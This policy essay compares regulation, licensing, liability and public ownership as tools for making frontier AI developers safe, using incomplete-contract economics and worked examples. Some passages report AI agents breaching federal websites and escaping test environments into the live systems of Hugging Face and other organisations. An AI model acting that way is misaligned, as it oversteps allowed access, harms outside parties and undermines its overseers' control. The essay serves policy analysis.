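# Regulating private AI developers or owning them: which instrument can secure safety

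## What regulating and owning an AI developer each mean

Regulation and public ownership are the two main ways for a government to control how a company behaves. A government that regulates a company leaves it privately owned, sets rules for it and enforces them by inspecting it, fining it or withdrawing its permission to operate. A government that owns a company has the right to decide what it does. Countries have chosen differently for nuclear power. The French state owns EDF, which runs the country's nuclear power stations, while in the United States private companies run most of the stations under licences from a federal agency.

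The same choice now arises for frontier developers, the companies or public bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions on many subjects, while older AI systems mostly did one task each. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of them in private hands. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and California's based theirs on computing power. According to the National Law Review, the state's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The law places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

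### Why governments have a reason to act

An AI model can hurt people who neither built it nor bought it. If a criminal uses a model to find a weakness in a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the damage. In September 2026, TIME journalists asked President Donald Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had breached federal government websites, and he answered that the companies were not allowed to do that (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will take more of this kind of risk than the people exposed to it would accept. This is the usual argument for controlling a factory that pollutes a river, and it holds even if nobody at the company is reckless.

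With AI the argument is harder to act on, because nobody can measure the risk well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Companies in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet reliability thresholds of that kind. Tests before release also often fail to predict how a model will behave in use. The report adds that competition may force companies to trade off faster releases against work on reducing risk, and that legal liability for many harms remains unclear. Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful policies, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed.

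Developers have their own reasons to be careful, because in a disaster they would lose customers, staff and perhaps the company. But those losses could be far smaller than the harm to everyone else, and the gap is widest for rare, very large accidents.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Few people with power over the matter discussed it until 2026, when developers asked for regulation and politicians on the right and the left talked about public stakes. By June both Trump, a Republican, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who sits with the Democrats, had expressed interest in having the government take shares in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI Companies* (2026). In July, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026), the Financial Times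 reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a plan for the leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. By September Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were both calling for government rules, though Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) notes that neither spoke of nationalisation. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, argued that the developers wanted the state to take over their legal liabilities and steady their finances. Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the developers but "might" take shares in them, and he repeated his opposition to AI regulation. By the start of December his administration held stakes in 41 companies across several industries, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Democrats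 had also won control of the Congress that sits from January 2027. Sanders plans to bring a bill restricting advanced AI before that Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### Rules, licences, liability and ownership

The instruments a government can use differ in whether the state acts before or after harm, and in who makes the decisions that no rule covers. The second difference matters because nobody can write rules that settle every situation in advance, especially for a technology that changes within months.

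When a government regulates an AI developer, it sets out, before any harm occurs, what the developer must or must not do, then checks compliance and punishes breaches. California, for example, requires developers to publish the results of catastrophic-risk assessments, which large developers carry out under their own safety frameworks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). The developer decides everything the rule leaves open, which in California is a good deal, including whether the results are reassuring enough to go ahead.

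A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before an activity, and that an agency can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. An ordinary rule, by contrast, lets the developer proceed without asking first, as long as it complies. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a form of licensing in September 2026, in a bill that would require government authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models and approval before deploying them. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide published *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump rejected licensing and offered developers a voluntary 30-day route for showing models to the government before release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Even a strict licensing agency decides only the matters that need its permission, so the developer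 still decides whom to hire, how many people to put on safety work and which research to pursue.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The state acts, through its courts, only after someone has been hurt, and until then the developer makes every decision. Liability can still change conduct beforehand, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. That reason is weaker when the company could not afford the full bill, or when the victims cannot show what caused their loss. Showing the cause is a problem with AI because researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output.

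Public ownership means that the state holds the right to decide what the developer does, whether or not it also takes the profits. Officials need no rule to act before harm occurs. As owner, the state decides whatever no law or contract settles, a power economists call "residual control rights". In practice, ministers seldom run a company day to day. They appoint managers, who make most decisions knowing that ministers can overrule or replace them.

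In practice, governments mix these instruments, and they can gain a lot of control over a developer without buying it. The Cairo Review describes a likely path for the United States that starts with compulsory reporting and testing, moves to government permission for some deployments, and then to classified projects and government direction of some of the developers' capacity. On this path, a takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis arrives. The legal owner may stay the same throughout while officials make more and more of the decisions.

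### A financial stake is not control

A share in a company normally gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value and a say in its decisions. Contracts can separate the two, and the US government has recently used them to get each without the other.

Under terms that Intel announced in August 2025, the U.S. government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion. Trump claimed to TIME that the stake had made the government about $60 billion. But the government took no board seat or governance rights, got no right to more information than other investors, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on shareholder matters, with limited exceptions. The shares therefore gave officials no say in how Intel makes chips.

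When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists what the government can block, including the transfer of production or jobs abroad and some plant closures. The government can also appoint and remove one independent director. The share pays no dividends. Trump (2025) wrote in a letter that it gives the president "the ability to oversee U.S. Steel's activities", but the private owner still decides everything outside the listed subjects, and in this respect a golden share is closer to a licence than to ownership.

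Senator Bernie Sanders proposes giving the public both a financial stake in AI companies and votes in their decisions. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block harmful decisions. Sanders had earlier explained in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have equal representation with the private side. With half the votes, the government could stop a proposal but not pass one against the other half, so control would be shared. A public body could still stop a decision that nobody had listed in advance, which neither the Intel shares nor the golden share allows. The 5% stake that Altman reportedly floated would carry too few votes to stop anything, unless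 a special agreement added a veto.

### An example: three more months before release

Suppose a developer has trained a model and, before releasing it, tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The model scores higher than its predecessor and close to the level at which the developer has said it would add protections, but the testers cannot tell whether it would help a real attacker. Three more months of testing would settle the question, but the delay would cost the company $2 billion because customers would move to a rival.

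Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model's release for extra tests would cost its developer $2 billion. There is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, a dangerous model would do $500 billion of harm, and the tests would catch the danger in time. Releasing now then carries an expected harm of 0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion, five times the cost of waiting. But if only $25 billion of the harm would fall on the developer, through lost customers and a ruined reputation, its own expected loss is 0.02 × $25 billion = $0.5 billion, a quarter of the cost of waiting. A chief executive who considers only the company's finances would release the model, even though society as a whole would be better off if the company waited. The case for waiting is weaker if a rival would release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, which one developer's delay cannot prevent.

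| Instrument | Who decides whether to wait | What that person loses by waiting | What that person loses if the released model does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The developer's chief executive | $2 billion of the company's money, perhaps the job | Reputation and customers, plus a fine if the release broke a written rule |
| Licence | An official at the licensing agency | Little beyond complaints from the developer and its political allies | Career and the agency's standing |
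| Liability | The developer's chief executive | The same $2 billion | Reputation and customers, plus damages, up to what the company can pay |
| Public ownership | A manager whom ministers appoint, or a minister | None of their own money, but the treasury earns less and ministries that want the model get it late | Office, after an inquiry or an election |

Because the test result is ambiguous, much depends on how each instrument handles doubt. A rule against releasing models that fail the test does not stop the release, since this model has not clearly failed. A rule that the developer publish its results lets it publish them and release the model the same day. Under a licence, the official can withhold approval because the result is in doubt. Under liability, a court asks years later whether a careful company would have waited. A state owner can order the three-month wait without proving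 anything to anyone.

A state owner will not necessarily give the order. An official who loses nothing by delay may hold back safe models for too long, and one who badly wants the model may be less careful than a private company. A 2026 dispute gives some support to the second possibility. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US military on condition that nobody use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back against those limits. The dispute was about use rather than release, but the government was the party asking for fewer restrictions. Private developers do not always follow the arithmetic above. Anthropic, for example, kept a model called Mythos from the general public because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organisations.

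A stake like the one in Intel would leave the decision with the chief executive, but with 10% of the shares, the treasury would bear about $200 million of the cost of waiting. A golden share would affect the decision only if it let the government block model releases.

In a similar case in mid-2026, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, the officials gave no evidence or specifics, and Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic, which had already judged the model ready, maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify the restriction. There was no settled procedure for who should decide, and the cloud companies, the developers, the intelligence agencies and the White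 House appear to have improvised one.

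## When ownership makes a difference: the economic theory

When US officials restricted access to Fable 5, they and Anthropic disagreed about a decision that no rule had settled. Since the 1980s, economists have asked whether it matters if the government or a private owner makes such decisions. They began with a case in which it does not matter, because ownership becomes important where real industries differ from that case.

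### When a private producer does as well as the state

Sappington and Stiglitz (1987), in *Privatization, Information and Incentives*, imagined a government that wants a product but does not know what it costs to make. At least two firms could make it. They are equally uncertain about the cost, and they accept risk as long as they expect to break even on average. The government knows only the value to society, V(Q), of each quantity of output Q. It auctions the right to produce and promises to pay the winner V(Q) for whatever quantity it delivers.

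Suppose the product is worth $10 billion to the public and will cost either $4 billion or $12 billion to make, with equal odds. The winner learns the true cost after the auction. If it is $4 billion, the winner makes the product, collects $10 billion and keeps $6 billion. If it is $12 billion, the winner does not make the product, which is also best for the public because it would cost more than it is worth. The right to produce is therefore worth $3 billion on average, and competing bidders push the price up to about that. The government gets the whole expected gain without knowing the costs.

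The payment also gives the producer as much reason as the public has to prevent harm. If the product would do $3 billion of damage, its value to society falls to $7 billion and so does the payment, so the producer loses a dollar for every dollar of harm.

Sappington and Stiglitz called this result the Fundamental Privatization Theorem. Under the conditions they listed, public production cannot improve on private production. They knew of no major case in which a government had used the auction. They treated the theorem as a checklist, since each condition that fails is a possible reason for the state to produce something itself.

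### Which conditions fail for AI

For frontier developers, most of these conditions fail. The auction needs a producer that can bear any loss, but companies can go bankrupt. Sappington and Stiglitz's own example was national defence, where the losses from a failure could be far larger than any guarantee a private producer could put up, so no financial penalty could make the producer careful enough. The $500 billion accident in the earlier model-release example raises the same problem. Sappington and Stiglitz did not conclude that the state should take over, because officials who fail also face limited penalties, and state producers still buy much of what they need from private firms.

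A contract would also have to cover every event in advance. Sappington and Stiglitz thought this least realistic where the technology is complex and changes often. Someone drafting terms for chatbots a few years ago would hardly have foreseen agents that might breach government websites. When something unforeseen happens, the two sides have to renegotiate. Firms that expect this will take it into account in their bids, so the auction may go to the best bargainer instead of the firm with the lowest costs.

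The government may not know what the output is worth. This is likely when a new product's features change quickly, or when officials would have to add up many people's conflicting wishes. Sappington and Stiglitz used education as an example. People cannot define it precisely, are often unsure how much they value it, and keep changing their idea of what is adequate, so continuing public supervision may be worthwhile. Similarly, nobody has a figure for the value of releasing an AI model three months earlier, after allowing for the risk that it helps an attacker.

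Even a government that knew exactly what it wanted from a developer would have to measure the result. Safety is much harder to observe than coding ability, which customers can judge quickly, because tests before release are poor predictors of how a model behaves in use. Sappington and Stiglitz left open whether public or private producers cope better when output is hard to measure.

They also discussed cases where the government knows something producers do not. If officials can pass on that knowledge only by working closely with the producer, the better arrangement may be the one that makes this easiest. If the officials in the Fable 5 case were relying on secret intelligence, they could have shared it more easily with managers who worked for them.

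None of these failures shows that the state would do better. Sappington and Stiglitz pointed out that public and private firms look much alike from day to day, because ministers and shareholders both leave most decisions to managers. In their view, the main difference is that a government can intervene more easily in a firm it owns. Easy intervention is valuable when a task is new and complex and plans must change quickly, but managers of a state firm may spend too freely if they expect ministers to cover the losses. A regulator that watches a firm continuously can intervene more easily than a government facing an unregulated company, though less easily than an owner.

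### Incomplete contracts and residual control rights

Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (2003) argues that ownership would make no difference if the only difficulties were that the government could not see how hard a firm worked or what its costs were. The government could then achieve through a detailed initial contract with a private firm whatever it could achieve by owning the firm, because an owner has no special power when a contract has already settled everything.

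Ownership matters when contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not specify what must happen in every situation. The owner then holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

A contract may be incomplete because nobody thought of a situation in advance, or because a court could not check what happened. Economists call a fact verifiable if someone can prove it to a court or another outside enforcer, and it is not enough that both parties know it. Suppose a developer halves the time its testers spend on a model, and both the company's engineers and the government's experts believe this made the model less safe. The hours are verifiable because the company keeps records, but the loss of safety is not if no judge could tell how large it was or whether the shorter tests caused it. A contract can set a minimum number of hours, provided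 somebody thought of it, but it cannot make the developer pay for the lost safety.

This theory was developed for government purchasing, but it also applies to regulation. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, wrote mainly about private prisons, but they observe in a footnote that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract, so a company that runs a prison under a five-year contract is in the same position as one that operates for five years under a set of rules. Seen this way, a safety law is an AI developer's contract, and the developer decides whatever the law leaves open. The comparison is imperfect because a legislature can change a rule without the company's consent, while neither party to a contract can change its terms alone.

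### The Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model

The model has a government, a manager and a facility. For an AI developer, the facility would be its computers, software and models. Under private ownership the manager owns the facility and works for the government as a contractor. Under public ownership the government owns it and employs the manager. In both cases the government and the manager agree on a basic service at a fixed price. The government is assumed to want what is best for society.

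The manager then looks for ways to cut costs and raise quality. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), as when a prison hires fewer guards or an AI developer shortens its safety tests. Effort i on quality raises it by β(i), net of the improvement's cost, for example by inventing a better way of recognising dangerous requests. Neither kind of change breaks the contract. The government and the manager can both see the efforts and their results, but neither can prove them in court.

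Any change in how the facility works needs the owner's approval. A private owner can therefore cut costs without asking anyone. But to profit from better quality, the owner must persuade the government to pay more than the contract requires, and the model assumes that the two split the gain equally. A public manager must get the government's approval and bargain with it for both kinds of change.

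The public manager is also easier to replace. Once the manager has had an idea, the government can hire someone else to carry out part of it. The share of the gains from the idea that the government cannot get without the original manager is called λ (lambda). It ranges from 1, when the manager is irreplaceable, to 0, when the manager earns nothing from new ideas and has no reason to look for any.

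Managers add effort until the benefit to them of the last unit equals its cost, which is 1 in the model. In the table, c′(e) is the saving from the last unit of cost-cutting effort, b′(e) is the damage that unit does to quality, and β′(i) is the gain from the last unit of quality effort.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
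| Private ownership | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

The damage b′(e) does not appear in the private owner's condition, because the owner keeps all the savings while the government bears all the damage. The public manager's condition includes it because the government weighs a cut's effect on quality before approving it. But the public manager receives at most half of any gain, and less if the government can find a replacement.

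Hart and colleagues drew five propositions from these conditions. Proposition 1 is that a private owner puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality. Proposition 2 is that a public manager puts too little effort into both. The public manager also puts less effort into quality than a private owner would, unless the manager is irreplaceable, in which case their efforts are equal.

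Propositions 3 and 4 give the conditions under which each arrangement is clearly better. Private ownership is better if cutting costs does little damage to quality. It is also better if there are few costs to cut and the public manager is replaceable, because the private owner then has a stronger incentive to improve quality and little opportunity to harm it by cutting costs. Public ownership is better if the damage from cutting costs nearly cancels the savings, and either the public manager is almost irreplaceable or new ideas would improve quality very little. Under Proposition 5, costs are always lower with private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

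The model may also explain why critics and supporters of privatisation can both be right about their own industry. Critics tend to have in mind services where b(e) is large, while supporters think of services where new ideas matter. A frontier developer has both features, and the model gives a clear answer only when one of them is weak.

### A worked example

Hart and colleagues gave no numbers, so the functions and figures here are illustrative, not theirs. Let the saving be c(e) = 2√e, the quality gain β(i) = 2√i, and the damage to safety b(e) = θc(e), where θ is the damage done for each dollar saved. Hart and colleagues assume that the growth of damage never slows as cost-cutting continues. Here it does slow, because damage is proportional to savings, but every condition in the table still has a single solution. Let one unit be $100 million, and assume the public manager is irreplaceable,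 so λ = 1.

A private owner sets c′(e) = 1/√e equal to 1, which gives e = 1. The owner spends $100 million of effort to save $200 million, however much damage this does. For quality, the owner sets ½ × 1/√i equal to 1, which gives i = 0.25, so $25 million of effort produces a gain of $100 million. The total surplus over the basic service is 2(1 − θ) − 0.25.

A public manager solves ½(1 − θ)/√e = 1, which gives √e = (1 − θ)/2. The manager therefore puts less effort into cutting costs as the damage per dollar saved grows. Effort on quality is the same as the private owner's. The surplus under public ownership is 0.75(1 + (1 − θ)²), which exceeds the surplus under private ownership when θ is above 1/3, or about 33 cents of damage per dollar saved.

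| Damage per dollar saved (θ) | Best possible | Private owner, no rule | Public owner, λ = 1 | Public owner, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200m | $175m | $150m | $88m |
| 1/3 | $144m | $108m | $108m | $63m |
| 0.5 | $125m | $75m | $94m | $55m |
| 0.9 | $101m | −$5m | $76m | $44m |

At θ = 0.9, the private owner puts in $100 million of effort to save $200 million, and does $180 million of damage in the process. The resulting loss cancels all the benefit of the owner's work on quality. With λ = 0.5, however, a public owner does better than a private one only if θ is above about 0.63, because a manager who is easy to replace has less reason to think of improvements.

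Suppose the government leaves the developer private but charges it, by rule, a share v of the damage. Expected fines could work this way, for example if the fine equals the damage and inspectors prove a fraction v of it. The owner then cuts costs only until √e = 1 − vθ. At θ = 0.9, the private developer does as well as a public one with λ = 1 when v is about 94%. The private owner still cuts slightly too much and the public manager slightly too little, but the resulting losses are equal.

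The required share depends heavily on the other numbers. When λ = 1, it is 1.5 − 0.5/θ, so at θ = 0.5 the government needs to charge for only half the damage. When λ = 0.5 and θ = 0.9, about 37% is enough, because the private owner's work on quality offsets a good deal of uncharged damage. If the government could charge for all the damage, the private developer would do better than the public one at every value of θ below 1.

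The original model has no such charge because it assumes that damage cannot be verified. In practice verifiability is a matter of degree, and in the example the choice between regulation and ownership depends on how large v can be. A government can make up for missed cases by setting fines above the damage, but only up to what the developer can pay. The example also assumes that the rule catches every kind of damage equally. If inspectors can prove only some kinds, the developer has a reason to switch to cuts whose damage they cannot prove, and the 94% would be too optimistic.

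### Prisons, weapons and other cases

Hart and colleagues applied the model to industries where governments had tried both public and private provision. They favoured private rubbish collection, where poor work does little lasting damage. They also favoured private weapons makers. Careless cost-cutting could be dangerous, but the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform, and new designs are very valuable. They favoured public prisons, because they thought the harm from cutting costs might be about as large as the savings and that new ideas would bring few gains.

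Their evidence on prisons shows how detailed rules can still leave important things out. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards, but most required a prison to have a written policy without saying what it should be. The standards on food were fairly exact, while those on the use of force and the quality of guards were vague. A company called ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey partly because its bid assumed lower wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but the company could still hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

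The contract's terms were incomplete, but ESMOR also broke the contract by training its guards too little, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce the terms. An unenforced rule would have the same effect on an AI developer as no rule. The other evidence on prisons was thin. A Tennessee study counted 214 injuries in a private prison over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 in two state prisons, but the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

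Later research on outsourcing is more favourable to private contractors. Jordahl's survey sorted services by how hard it is to write contracts for them and found that outsourcing generally cut costs without hurting quality. It often worked reasonably well for fire protection and even prisons. Results were worse for credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. The main example was residential care for young people. The safety of an AI model seems closer to a credence good than to a service like rubbish collection, although none of this research covers accidents on the scale that worries AI experts.

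For the police and the armed forces, Hart and colleagues relied on a different argument. They imagined a government that sold its nuclear weapons to a private company and signed a contract for their use in an emergency. The company could threaten to withhold the weapons unless the government paid a huge sum. A general employed by the state could try something similar, but the government could dismiss the general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for the company to clearly break its contract, and by then it might be too late. This is probably the part of the paper most relevant to very dangerous AI systems. It also suggests that regulators could remove much of the difference between regulation and ownership by issuing licences they can suspend on suspicion, but not by relying on fines for proven breaches.

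### A party that cares more about the outcome

The choice of owner may also depend on who cares most about the result. In *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, Besley and Ghatak (2001) found that when contracts are incomplete, a public good should belong to the party that values its benefits more. A public good is something like clean air, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. In their model, this holds even if the other party, which in AI would be the private developer, makes the main investment.

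On this argument, whoever values safety more should own the developer. That might be expected to be the state, since safety protects everybody and a company gains only part of the benefit, but it depends on what the particular government values. In the dispute over military use of Claude, Anthropic seems to have cared more about restraint than the Pentagon did.

### Objections to the model

Hart and colleagues assumed that nobody can verify the firm's costs. Dalen and Moen, in *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*, assume that costs can be verified, which lets the government pay part of them for a private firm. The firm then keeps only part of what it saves, so it has less reason to save money by lowering quality. In the worked example at θ = 0.9, the government would have to cover 90% of the costs to bring cost-cutting down to the best level.

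Such a contract gives managers little reason to avoid luxuries, because they pay only a tenth of each bill. Dalen and Moen assume that an owner can watch a manager's spending more closely than an outside government can, and they conclude that public ownership is still preferable where a firm's temptation to lower quality is important. But if regulators could read a private developer's accounts as well as an owner could, cost-sharing would remove much of the reason for taking the developer over.

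In *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, Schmitz (2023) objects to another assumption, that the government and the manager know the same things. If they did, they would always reach a sensible agreement, so the theory cannot explain the bad decisions that real governments and firms make after they start working together. The theory also implies that ownership stops mattering once the government can write contracts that reward good results. Schmitz shows that when one side knows more, ownership matters even if such contracts are possible. This weakens the claim that better measurement of safety would by itself make regulation as good as ownership.

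The later paper *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz 2025) helps to show how this happens, though it compares two ways of working with a private contractor, not public with private ownership. Suppose a developer could adapt a model to some new danger, and the change would be worth $100 million to the government. The cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, and only the developer knows it. A government that doesn't own the developer does best to offer $50 million, since a higher offer would overpay too often. The developer refuses if the cost is higher than that, so a worthwhile change costing $60 million never happens. Averaged over all possible costs, the loss is $12.5 million.

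A government that works closely with the developer can spend money to find out the true cost and then pay exactly that. If finding out costs less than $12.5 million, the closer relationship is better. If it costs between $12.5 million and $25 million, officials will still pay for the information to avoid overpaying the developer, but it costs more than the better decisions are worth. Closer involvement can therefore make things worse even when officials use it sensibly. Hart and colleagues deliberately set such questions aside, including the information a government loses by contracting out, which Klaus Schmidt had studied in 1996.

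The most hostile critic, the lawyer McGaughey (2025), rejects the claim that private contractors always cut costs and innovate more than public employees if the government can set the terms in regulation. In *Is public ownership or privatisation better?*, a World Inequality Lab working paper, he argues that contractors' employees have no more reason to innovate than civil servants, and that the law allows a government to give public employees the same authority, incentives and job security as contractors. He also thinks that governments answerable to voters have more reason to improve quality than a contractor without competitors.

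Some of this fits inside the model. Giving public managers more security and a larger reward amounts to raising λ, and in the worked example, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increases the public surplus at θ = 0.9 from $44 million to $76 million. But hiring managers does not free private firms from the temptation to cut costs because, as Hart and colleagues noted, owners and managers can share the savings and still ignore the damage to everyone else. McGaughey also overstates their conclusion, since they found that private quality could be higher or lower and made a case for public prisons.

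His point about setting the terms is more important for AI. In the model, the government has to pay a private owner for every improvement that the contract does not cover. A regulator can order the improvement without giving up half the gain. But a developer has less reason to invent a new safeguard if it expects regulators to make each one compulsory at the developer's expense. Whether the power to set terms helps therefore depends on how much of the necessary safety work is already known and how much has still to be discovered. McGaughey does not think regulation can fully replace ownership. In his view, rules can only set outer limits, such as a maximum price or a minimum standard, and a private monopoly's profits use up money that could have gone into public investment.

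### What the model leaves out

In the model the government is the only customer, but frontier developers sell to millions of people and firms, who pay more for a better product without any negotiation with officials. Hart and colleagues accept that private supply would be ideal if buyers could judge quality and many firms competed at every level of quality. If the worked example includes customers who pay the full value of quality improvements, the point at which public ownership wins rises from θ = 1/3 to about 0.55. But customers pay for what they notice and are unlikely to pay for protections that benefit strangers, so competition for customers does more to make models useful than to make them safe.

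The model has one facility and no alternative, but a real developer that shortens its tests may also win customers from a slower competitor. This gain comes at the competitor's expense and does not benefit society, so private owners have even more reason to hurry than in the model. Public ownership of one company would not change the incentives of the others, and ministers might want their own developer to win the race. However, rivals also make it easier to judge performance. Sappington and Stiglitz pointed out that when only one firm makes a product, there is no natural standard for comparison, and this is a problem for state firms as well as private ones.

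The government in the basic model is also honest and public-spirited. When Hart and colleagues relaxed this assumption, they found that a politician who takes bribes will privatise too much, because a company will pay more for a profitable contract than a manager will pay for an insecure job. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will privatise too little. They thought a reformer should decide which problem is worse in a given country before choosing between public and private ownership. Schmitz found in *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts* that shared ownership can sometimes be best.

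The most serious omission for AI is very large or permanent harm. Hart and colleagues assumed that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the saving, though they acknowledged that it could. In the earlier example of a model release, the expected harm was five times the saving. When damage exceeds savings, their theory implies that private owners have a reason to look for dangerous shortcuts. Suppose an owner finds a shortcut that would save $200 million and do $300 million of damage. The government would be willing to pay the owner not to use it. If they split the $100 million gained from dropping the shortcut evenly, the owner would receive $250 million, more than the shortcut itself would earn. A state owner would refuse the shortcut, and a regulator with the power to forbid it could do the same.

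All this assumes that the government can see the damage in advance. In the model, the manager has an idea, both sides learn what it would do, and they bargain before anyone acts on it. But a developer and a government may learn about a danger only after release, when an AI model has already helped an attacker or thousands of people have copies of it. Bargaining at that point cannot undo the harm already done. A state owner's right to refuse, like a licensing agency's, is useful only if somebody recognises the danger in time.

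## The case for rules and licences

Licensing lets a government refuse a developer permission to go ahead while leaving the company's shares, staff and research in private hands. In the terms of the theory, it transfers one residual control right from the owner to an official, the right to decide whether to go ahead when the evidence is unclear. Supporters of licensing think this one right provides most of the safety a government could get by buying the company.

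The Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model gives some support to rules and licences. In it, a private owner puts at least as much effort into quality as a public manager does, and does harm mainly through cost cuts that nobody else has to approve. A licence requires outside approval just before a cut in safety testing could hurt anybody. This works only if the cut is visible in what the developer submits, which depends on how much of safe conduct anyone can specify and check.

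### One public decision, many private ones

An agency that decides whether to allow a release needs enough specialists to judge a developer's evidence about a finished model, while a ministry that owned the developer would also be responsible for its research, hiring and computing budget. Those choices affect safety too, but officials have no obvious advantage in making them, and their mistakes would slow useful work as well as dangerous work.

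A licence also binds a developer's competitors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the heads of the largest developers said publicly in September 2026 that none of them could slow down alone. In the earlier example, waiting cost the company $2 billion in customers lost to a rival. If the rival has to satisfy the same agency, fewer customers will leave. If that halves the loss to $1 billion, the chief executive still prefers to release, since the company's own expected loss from a disaster is only $0.5 billion. But the gap shrinks from $1.5 billion to $0.5 billion, so a much smaller penalty would close it. Ownership would have this effect only if the state owned every serious competitor, and neither instrument binds a rival abroad.

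Having several private developers also lets an agency compare them. If one company claims that a test for weapons knowledge takes three months, and two others have finished it in five weeks, officials have grounds to doubt the claim even if they know nothing about the company's costs. Something similar happened in 2026 without an agency. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had got into the live systems of real organisations. An agency that received reports from every developer could order such a search whenever one of them reported an incident. Officials learn little from comparing developers, though, when all of them take the same shortcut.

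Rules are also easier to change than ownership. Buying or selling a company can take years, while a legislature can amend a threshold in one session. In the United States, California required published safety plans in 2025, and Illinois built on that approach in 2026 by adding compulsory outside audits. Legislators can loosen rules just as easily. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that the privacy group EPIC says dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

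The case for a licence also depends on which models the agency holds back. Suppose it reviews ten models in a year, and one is the doubtful model from the example, where a $2 billion delay avoids an expected $10 billion of harm. The other nine cost as much to delay, but each has only a 0.01% chance of doing the same damage. Holding all ten costs $20 billion and avoids about $10.5 billion of harm. The agency can hold the doubtful model and up to four of the others before the delays cost more than the harm they prevent. These figures count the whole $2 billion as a loss to society, although some of it would simply go to a rival, so the agency probably has a little more room for error, but it still has to clear most safe models quickly.

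### From the proposals of 2023 to the calls of 2026

The argument for licensing frontier developers took shape in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons why ordinary rules might not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly when people copy or steal them. They wanted governments to start with safety standards and duties to register and report, so that officials would know what developers were doing. They reserved licences for "the highest-risk AI activities", where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

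Anderljung and colleagues also considered when a developer should need the licence. A licence to deploy a model widely is closer to what governments already require in other high-risk industries. But it does nothing about a model stolen before release, so they suggested a licence to develop models as a useful complement.

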